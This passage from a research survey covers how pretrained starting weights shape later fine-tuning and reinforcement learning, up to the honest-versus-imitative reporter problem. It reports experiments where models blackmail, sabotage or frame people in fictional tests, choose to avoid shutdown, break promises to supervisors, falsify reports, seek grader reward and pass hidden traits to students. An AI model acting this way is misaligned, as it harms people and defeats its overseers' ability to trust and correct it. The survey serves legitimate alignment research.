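Further training can change a model's preference between rules. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave two GPT-3 models ambiguous examples in their prompts, without changing their weights. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original model tended to rely on surface cues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning. The instruction training may have included similar tasks, so the result doesn't show that it creates a general preference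 for meaning.

### How a random output layer distorts pretrained features

Even if pretraining provides the right features, fine-tuning can damage them. Developers often replace a pretrained network's output layer with a new one suited to the new task, and they usually start its weights at random values or zero. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how this can reduce OOD accuracy. (They are a different group from the Kumar and colleagues who studied grokking.)

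A network with two inputs shows how the damage happens. Its pretrained layer computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a new output weight a multiplies that feature. The true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the network would match it exactly with a = 2 and no change to b₁ or b₂. The only training example has input (1, 0) and target 2.

Training only the output weight a brings it to 2, and the network then also outputs the correct value, 2, on the new input (0, 1). If all the weights train and a starts at 0, a and b₁ grow together until their product is 2. In gradient flow, b₁² − a² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends with a at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. Because x₂ is 0 in the training example, b₂ never changes. The network therefore outputs about 1.25 on (0, 1), even though it fits the training example perfectly.

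Kumar and colleagues proposed training the output layer first and then the whole network. In this example, the first stage already sets a to 2, so the second has nothing left to correct and the feature stays intact. Across a range of image tasks, average accuracy was:

| Method | Images like the training data | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Train all layers from a new output layer | 85.1% | 59.3% |
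| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Accuracy rose most, from 55.5% to 80.7%, for networks trained on sketches and tested on photos, clip art and paintings. Training the output layer first made the network's features change about 20 times less on one set of animal photos. Stopping early was not enough to prevent the damage. Even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, training all the layers at once reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

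The design requires no OOD examples, and training one layer takes little compute. But it protects whatever features pretraining produced, including unwanted ones. Kumar and colleagues found that training all the layers could do better than training only the output layer when the pretrained features were weaker or the OOD images were very similar to the training images.

More recent results don't support a general rule of leaving pretrained features alone. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods across six kinds of training images. Training only the output layer gave the lowest OOD accuracy, 61% on average, and training all the layers gave the highest, 73%. This reverses the earlier ranking of these two methods. The result is weaker evidence against training the output layer first and then the rest, because the second stage can still improve the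 features.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) analyzes this mixture of pretrained and random weights in very wide networks, which earlier results did not directly cover. Many language models don't have this problem because developers keep the pretrained output layer, which already predicts the next word. It can still arise in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and usually need a new output layer that produces a single number.

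### How much a shared pretrained start fixes

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights on the same data, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The copies' scores on sentences with swapped subjects and objects varied widely, so these two factors can have a large effect. Because the experiment varied both together, it can't separate their contributions.

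On ordinary test examples, two copies still gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. They also shared some mistakes. A model that only checks for shared words would wrongly say that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor", and no copy scored above 4% on pairs like this. The shared weights and data almost always led to the wrong answer on these pairs, but they did not determine how well a copy handled swapped subjects and objects.

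*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that grouping the copies by their scores on difficult sentences gave essentially the same groups as grouping them by the region of low loss where they ended.

Random seeds still matter in later fine-tuning experiments, though the random choice of test examples can exaggerate their effect. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation reflected real differences in performance between runs. *Assessing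 the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found significant variation between seeds, both in overall scores and in answers to individual questions.

These studies did not vary the pretrained weights, so they could not measure how much pretraining contributes to the variation. McCoy and colleagues guessed that results would vary even more if pretraining were repeated with different seeds. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) analyzed 98 fine-tuned models from seven pretraining seeds and attributed 89.9% of the variation in generalization to the pretraining seed, and the rest to fine-tuning seeds and other chance differences.

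A developer could not have identified the good starting points from the pretraining loss. The study also fine-tuned models from 266 pretraining seeds, using checkpoints with nearly the same loss, and the fine-tuned models still generalized very differently.

A pretraining seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. To separate their effects, the study combined the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each of the ten, and pretrained every new combination in full. In the original combinations, three seeds had generalization scores between 0.30 and 0.41, and four scored between 0.06 and 0.13. High scores depended on particular combinations of initial weights and data order, so a designer can't expect the initial weights from a successful run to work as well with a different data order. This finding is about individual random draws at the usual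 scale. It leaves open whether changing the scale of a layer, as in the sorting experiments, would work more reliably.

The 89.9% figure may not hold for other tasks. The BERT copies showed that chance in fine-tuning can also matter a great deal, at least when the pretrained weights don't strongly favor one rule.

Other recent studies support a lasting effect of pretraining in larger models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Gemma, another family of language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces human-like errors of judgment in language models to pretraining, but finds that fine-tuning can modify them. It used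 three seeds per model, too few to measure rare outcomes.

Fine-tuning data can still override the starting point, but the amount of contradicting data needed varies widely. Lovering and colleagues report that BERT often followed the shared-words rule even though 10% of the training examples in which the second sentence reused words from the first contradicted the rule. In one of the tasks by Warstadt and colleagues, RoBERTa-base abandoned a surface cue after training on data in which only 0.1% of the sentences contradicted it. A designer who can collect only a few examples of the intended behavior may therefore gain most from pretrained weights that already make the intended feature easy to use.

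## Language models given values before later training

Developers of language models have begun adding text that describes how an AI should behave to the early stages of training, hoping that later training will start from a model already inclined to behave that way. This is the closest that current large models come to a designed starting point for their values, although nobody chooses the weights directly.

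### Pretraining on text about AI

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, from novels about machines that turn on their makers to research on how a model might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text changes how a model behaves when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from ordinary text and one from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, showing AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

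The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended. The misaligned action usually had some appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers had generated documents about AIs in similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, but not for the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
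|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last model also did well on questions that had no matching documents, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But these questions came from writing on AI safety and had a two-choice format, just like the questions with matching documents, so they were still fairly close to what the documents covered.

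Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of pretraining persisted after both stages. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining.

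After further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs was also better aligned than the one with ordinary pretraining, although it had started out worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behavior clearly may be easier to train away from it. A designer therefore can't judge a starting point only by how the model behaves there, because later training may affect two starting points differently. However, documents about bad behavior did leave the model more misaligned after further training when it read them late.

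Good examples also worked when Tice and colleagues introduced them late, in an extra 1 billion tokens of training on a finished base model. This took about a tenth as many tokens of invented text as before. After the later training stages, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

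Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Chance probably can't explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but it might explain the rise from 45% to 51%. The good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples misbehaves much more widely. None of the models went through reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

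### Documents, stories and advice for Claude

Kutasov and colleagues studied models closer to those in use, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They put the models in fictional situations that gave them a motive to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime, and measured how often they did. Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model was put in a very different situation, with tools and a goal of its own, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the situation had a name other than Claude.

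They first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on similar situations in which the AI behaved well:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
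| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. They also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior, where training on test-like situations had brought little improvement. The quality of the answers was crucial, since misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

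Training a model on situations too similar to a test can make its test results misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there. Claude Opus 4.5 was not trained on such situations, yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a parenthesis network could score well on familiar strings despite having learned the wrong rule.

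Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. This method is the most like designing a starting point, since the training on documents and stories came before any chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI staying calm and setting boundaries in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

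The model did not fully adopt the new values, however. Its answers still differed depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Anthropic found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit would last by putting four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. The three versions that had already been trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage, and behavior continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

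This evidence comes from a few models at one company. The experiments on Sonnet 4 compared data sets directly, so they give good reason to think the data caused the differences. They can't show whether the same documents would work on another company's model. The improvement in the released models is harder to explain, because Anthropic changed several parts of their training at the same time.

### Same data, different starting weights

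In these studies, the models' starting weights differed only because the models had been trained on different text, so the effect of the weights is hard to separate from that of the data. Adding documents late worked well, which suggests that their content matters more than including them from the start. To measure the effect of the weights, researchers would need to train models with different starting weights on the same data.

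Research on subliminal learning has given language models preferences by fine-tuning them on lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer cats as well.

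Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied parentheses, repeated this with a model of 7 billion weights in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The student named cats as its favorite animal in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about a single gradient step. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and one step of training on the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes one step toward matching the teacher's outputs on an unrelated input. If J holds the slopes of the outputs on that input at the shared starting weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. For squared error and a learning rate ε, the student's weights move by

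Δ_S = εJᵀJΔ_T

The dot product of the two steps is therefore Δ_T·Δ_S = ε‖JΔ_T‖², which is never negative. The teacher's step was in the direction that reduces the loss on the trait, so to a first approximation the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the unrelated input was.

For example, a teacher and a student might both use the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights starting at (0, 0). Training the teacher to give a high output on the input (1, 2) moves its weights to (1, 2), which raises that output to 5. On the unrelated input (1, −1), the trained teacher outputs −1. If the student takes one step toward that output with a learning rate of 0.5, its weights become (−0.5, 0.5). The student's output on (1, 2) then rises from 0 to 0.5, even though it never trained on that input.

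If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the distance between them also includes the difference between their starting points. That difference is usually much larger than the change the teacher learned, so the student's step need not point in a similar direction to the teacher's.

A small image classifier shows subliminal learning more clearly than a language model can. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a network with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. They then trained a student, which had the same initial weights as the teacher, to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified real digits with an average accuracy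 of 55% over 100 seeds, compared with 10% for guessing.

Li, Ying and colleagues changed the student's initial weights in a similar experiment. The student reached 75% accuracy when it started with the teacher's initial weights, but only 9.5%, no better than chance, when it started with different ones. The student can learn about digits from noise only because its weights are arranged like the teacher's, so this is strong evidence that the initial weights can determine what a network learns from a data set.

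The single-step argument does not guarantee that the two movements stay aligned over many steps. Kitkana and Arora found that the gradients for matching the teacher and for classifying digits pointed slightly in the same direction on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they removed the part the two gradients shared at every step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

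For language models, the role of the starting weights is less clear. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in only 13% without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to a direction added to the model's internal signals, and reports that a similar mechanism could not explain the effect in the image classifier. The effect may therefore have different causes in the two experiments.

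Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights. They also tested which parts of a shared history matter, using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers:

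| What teacher and student shared in pretraining | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data | 97% | 86% |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 37% |
| Data only | 16% | 48% |
| Neither | 19% | 37% |

("Data" here means the order of the text for Pythia and its source for OLMo.)

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, although the first results of Cloud and colleagues suggested it might be. In Pythia, it still made a large difference after 143,000 steps of pretraining. Among the students counted in the table, the typical gain in preference was 6.0 percentage points with shared initial weights and 0.8 with nothing shared. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage. Random initial weights can thus have an effect that survives long training, but they don't always. When the effect does survive, it helps a student copy a trait that its teacher already has,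 but doesn't produce the trait by itself.

### When rewards preserve the start

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for values learned earlier, because the grader scores what a model does and usually not its reasons. The research group behind *Alignment Pretraining* examined this in a simple model. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, each possible behavior i has an adjustable number θ_i that determines its probability p_i. If r_i is the reward for the behavior and r̄ is the current average reward, training changes θ_i at the rate

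dθ_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

When two behaviors earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. Suppose a model fails a task 90% of the time, succeeds 6% of the time through behavior aimed at helping the user, and succeeds 4% of the time through behavior aimed at getting a high score. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the formula gives 91.5% for the behavior aimed at helping and 7.5% for the behavior aimed at a high score. Swapping the two initial shares would swap the final ones, but the success rate measured by the grader would rise in exactly the same way.

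Preparing a model's values in advance works best in this case, and the proposal to make a model honest early and keep it honest relies on a similar one. The outcome is different when the unwanted behavior earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns 0.8 on average because the model can't solve every task, while cheating always earns 1. A model that starts with little tendency to cheat first learns to do honest work, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. The starting point then affects only when the model switches, much as large initial weights affected only when networks generalized in many grokking experiments.

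Geodesic warns that these examples prove nothing about language models. Even in the simple model, runs from the same starting point could by chance end with different behaviors when training used small samples of behavior, as real training does.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same competition with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and how strongly training reinforces an answer. For a trait present in a share p of answers, this covariance is p(1 − p)d, where d is the extra reinforcement for answers that have the trait. The trait spreads if d is positive and declines if it is negative. The speed also depends on the starting share, so at the same d, a trait found in half of all answers changes about 25 times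 as fast as one found in 1%. In a small simulated system, the equation matched the trait's rise and fall very closely.

### When rewards replace it

A reward-seeking model does what it expects the grader to reward. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves just like a model that shares their aims. Varied training may favor reward-seeking, because seeking reward works in every environment, while a habit suited to one kind of task earns rewards only there. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety let reward-seeking take over even when it was initially very rare.

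Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more varied safety training improved behavior. Both findings can be true if variety favors whatever behavior earns rewards across all of the training. That will be the intended behavior only if the graders reward it consistently.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 at four points during reinforcement learning aimed at general ability. To test honesty, they made two copies of the model from the first point and two from the last. They fine-tuned one copy in each pair on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. A model that acts only on its developers' wishes should be more honest after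 training on the first set of documents, and a reward-seeking model after training on the second.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. Early in training, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader wanted the task finished and 24% if they said the grader wanted honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

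At all four points, the researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence over the model grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The growth was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tasks raised the grader's influence on one such preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

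These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model much more responsive to its grader than it was earlier in training. The o3 run included no safety training, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning can erase values a model has already learned. Tice and colleagues didn't test this either, because they taught values early but did no reinforcement learning afterward. The o3 measurements also come from a single run, so nobody knows how much another run from the same starting weights would differ. Researchers can repeat training far more often with small agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the trained agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

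In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. The improvements also persisted when people tried to make the models misbehave. A developer who controls the rewards may therefore be able to use reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's good initial values rather than weaken them, but this requires a grader that can recognize the intended behavior.

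## Honest or imitative answers: can a starting point tip the balance?

On some questions, no grader can recognize the intended behavior. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI has a predictor, which works out what a camera will show after a series of actions, and a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal signals to answer questions about what is happening. Suppose a thief places a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the diamond. The predictor has to represent the screen to predict the image correctly, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong.

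Designers can only train the reporter on scenes where people can tell what happened. An honest reporter and one that imitates what a viewer would say both answer every training question correctly, but only the honest one reports a theft that viewers can't detect.

### Why a preference for simplicity favors imitation

Christiano gave illustrative numbers for this problem in 2021. Both solutions need the same model of the world, which might take about a trillion bits to write down. The honest solution also needs rules for translating that model into human language, which might take another 10,000 bits. A good world model already includes people and how they use words, so the imitative solution only has to find the part that represents the labeler's answer, which might take 1,000 bits.

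A training procedure biased toward shorter descriptions would therefore produce the imitative solution, which takes N + 1,000 bits, rather than the honest one, which takes N + 10,000. If each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, imitation starts out 2^9,000 times as likely. N doesn't affect this ratio because both solutions include the world model.

Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network, and their order might be different. Christiano and colleagues expect honest translation to be simpler when the predictor is small, because an imitative reporter has to contain a model of how people reason. The size of that model depends only on people, but the translation gets longer as the predictor represents the world less like we do. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, the translation has to identify people and diamonds from those atoms.

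### The starting weights as a prior

This argument doesn't mention initialization, but Christiano's account of gradient descent does. Christiano treats training as roughly equivalent to minimizing

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L is the loss, θ₀ is the starting weights, and λ sets how strongly distance from θ₀ is penalized. This penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centered on θ₀, so training favors solutions near the starting weights.

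The two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the start of the report shows this exactly when used as a small reporter. Let x₁ be 1 if the predictor represents the answer to a question as yes and −1 if no. Let x₂ be the same for the answer a person would give. A positive output means the reporter answers yes. On an easy training question with the answer yes, the input is (1, 1) and the target is 2. Training from weights (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5), the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. When the truth is yes but a person would say no, the input is (1, −1), and this reporter outputs 3, the honest answer. Training from weights (0, 3) ends at (−0.5, 2.5), and the output for the same input is −3, the imitative answer.

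The same reasoning changes the bit count. Suppose the starting weights already contain 9,500 of the 10,000 bits needed for honest translation. (This and the other rows below extend Christiano's example and are not Christiano's own figures.)

| What the start already contains | Bits left for honesty | Bits left for imitation | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model only | 10,000 | 1,000 | Imitative |
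| Also 9,500 bits of the translation | 500 | 1,000 | Honest |
| Also 9,500 bits of the translation and 800 bits of the imitation | 500 | 200 | Imitative |

The initialization must contain more than 9,000 bits of the translation before the honest solution requires less additional learning than the imitative one, so a design that supplies most of the translation could still fail. The last row is probably closest to a language model. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, so the imitative solution may require very little additional learning.

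Partial knowledge seems to speed up later learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model to match medical terms with their code numbers. The model learned no more of the terms it already partly knew after the tenth pass through the data, but it kept learning other terms up to the twentieth. However, the experiment did not involve two competing solutions, and the partly known terms may have been easier in other ways.

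Also, a rule that takes few bits to describe can still be far from the starting weights. Parity takes one sentence to describe, but gradient descent from random weights may never find it. The distance formula is most accurate in the lazy regime, where the network behaves like a linear model. In the rich regime, training need not reach the closest solution, as the difference-of-squares model showed. The bit count therefore helps show what a designed start would have to do, but it can't be used to predict what a particular network will learn.

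### What errors in the labels do

Christiano's second argument for imitation, which doesn't depend on simplicity, is that imitation fits the data better. When people make mistakes, an imitative model can predict those mistakes, while an honest model gives the right answer and is marked wrong.

In the two-weight model, a single labeling error is enough to make the starting point irrelevant. Suppose the training data also contain a question where the truth is yes but the labeler says no, so the input is (1, −1) and the target is −2. Only the weights (0, 2) fit both examples, and training reaches them from any starting point. With these weights, the output depends only on what the labeler says.

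Larger models don't switch to imitation after one error, but the evidence for it accumulates with each one. Suppose the honest solution gives the labeler's mistaken answer a probability of 1% and the imitative solution gives it 64%. Each mistake then favors imitation by a factor of 64, or 6 bits, so 84 mistakes would erase a 500-bit lead for honesty. If labelers get 1% of questions wrong, that takes about 8,400 questions. Even an initialization that contained the whole translation and none of the imitation would have a lead of only 1,000 bits, which 167 mistakes would erase.

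A starting point can decide between solutions that fit equally well, but if one of them keeps fitting better, it can only delay the switch to that one. A designer therefore has to work on the labels too. Christiano suggested training on comparisons between pairs of answers, and only when people are confident that one is better. Many labeling mistakes may do no harm, because the harmful ones are those the model could have foreseen. If a chair is hidden behind a table and neither the labeler nor the model has any idea that it's there, the labeler's wrong count gives imitation no advantage.

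### Making the honest solution cheaper

Christiano also proposed a way to remove imitation's advantage in simplicity. The network would have one world model and two output parts, or heads, one honest and one imitative. Training would specify it in two stages:

1. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
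2. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, but allows only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

The second stage would normally take N/2 bits to specify. But if the training questions are varied enough, only about one in 2^10,000 possible models of people would use words just as the honest head does. Requiring agreement rules out the others, so specifying the right one takes 10,000 fewer bits. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for imitation alone. In effect, the network learns language once, in the honest head, and uses it to model how people talk.

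Christiano thought this could only put honesty and imitation on an equal footing, not create a preference for honesty. To favor honesty, Christiano added questions that ordinary labelers get wrong and a slower, more careful process gets right. An imitator of the ordinary labelers would fail on these questions. An imitator of the careful process would still pass, so the plan also requires that process to be harder to imitate, at perhaps 2,000 bits. Christiano called the full set of assumptions somewhat heroic and expected few of the details to survive.

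Another difficulty with the plan is that the two heads can agree because the honest one has become a copy of the imitative one. This matters for any designed start. Christiano considered blocking changes to the honest head during the second stage, but suspected that gradient descent would lead to the same result anyway.

### Training a sequence of reporters

Another approach is to start with an honest reporter and keep it honest as the predictor becomes more capable. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote their report, covers 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Several involve training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. Training would require each reporter to differ from the previous one in a simple way, rather than requiring the last reporter to be simple. A natural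 way to do this is to start each reporter from the previous one's weights, which makes the proposal a chain of designed starting points.

The first predictor would be so simple that honest translation is probably the easiest way to answer questions about it. After that, each step only has to update the translation. Suppose every improvement in the predictor adds 200 bits to the translation, while switching to imitation takes 1,000 bits. After 50 improvements the translation has reached 10,000 bits, far more than imitation would have needed from scratch, but at every step updating the translation took fewer bits than switching.

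Many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about honest AI hold a similar view. They expect developers to train honesty early, when people can still check the answers, and expect it to last because keeping it takes only small updates. They also point out that a capable predictor already models what is going on, so reporting it may be the most natural way to answer. Earlier evidence from Geodesic's simple model gives this view some support, since reinforcement learning preserved an early lead when both behaviors earned the same reward.

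The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of making predictions. Its example uses the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid turn on and off by simple rules. One predictor might track every cell, and another might track gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no useful halfway point between the two. A predictor could change gradually from one method to the other by averaging their predictions and slowly shifting the weight, but an honest reporter needs a complete translation for the second method as soon as it has any weight.

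If that translation takes 3,000 bits and imitation takes 1,000, the smaller update is to answer honestly about whatever the predictor tracks by the old method and to imitate people on everything else. This mixed reporter would be hard to catch, because its honesty would depend on how the predictor represents each fact, which people can't see. The predictor might learn to convert between its two methods, which would give the reporter a simpler path, but the Alignment Research Center thinks the predictor could just as well put the same effort into improving the new method.

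The counterexample shows that the strategy can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every case they could think of, so they rejected any proposal with a single plausible failure. A developer who wants better odds could still use the strategy. How much it helps depends on how often networks acquire new methods in sudden jumps. Grokking shows that networks sometimes replace one solution with a very different one.

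### Do strong students copy weak supervisors?

Researchers began testing imitation directly in 2023, when Burns and colleagues used small language models as stand-ins for human labelers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels this recovered. If the small model is 60% accurate, the large one reaches 75%, and the large one would have reached 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. As EleutherAI's *Weak to strong* points out, a large model that copied the small one perfectly would recover none of it.

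The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks, but students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. That task is the closest to how developers train models with human feedback.

Burns and colleagues found clear signs of copying. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Christiano's second argument predicts this pattern, and Burns and colleagues note that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

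One explanation is that the mistakes were hard for the student to represent. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post with the same title, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who expects correct spelling can't predict the typos and learns the intended text instead. The post also predicts that this protection would fail if the large model's pretraining data had included a lot of the small model's output, because copying the small model would then be easy.

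A language model with human labelers is roughly in that situation, since most of its pretraining data is human writing. Burns and colleagues note that the students in their experiment had not learned to predict small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. Their results may therefore understate the problem of imitation.

### Changing the student before it sees the labels

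In one experiment, Burns and colleagues came close to testing a designed start. Before training students to predict people's preferences, they fine-tuned them to produce the conversations in the data set, including the answers that people had ranked worst. This extra stage did not reveal which answers people preferred, but it gave the student practice with the material. It raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10–20%, even when the comparison model had the same extra practice. Combined with stopping at the best moment, it brought the share to about 30–40%. (Finding the best moment required the correct labels, so a developer couldn't do this in practice.)

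Better starting weights therefore helped students learn more from flawed labels. But Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the extra stage made students copy fewer mistakes or just improved their ability at the task. Some of the answers may also have come from stronger models, which could have given the students useful information.

The confidence loss, another of their methods, rewards a student model for keeping its own predictions when they conflict with the labels. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The quality of the student's starting point matters more with this method because the student relies on the predictions it already makes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also stresses checking whether the strong model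 can already answer a question correctly before using weak labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried something like the sequence of reporters. They placed two models of intermediate size between the smallest model and the largest, and had each model supervise the next. This improved results on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences. Each new student started from its own pretrained weights and got only labels from the previous model, so the experiment did not test whether inherited weights keep a reporter honest.

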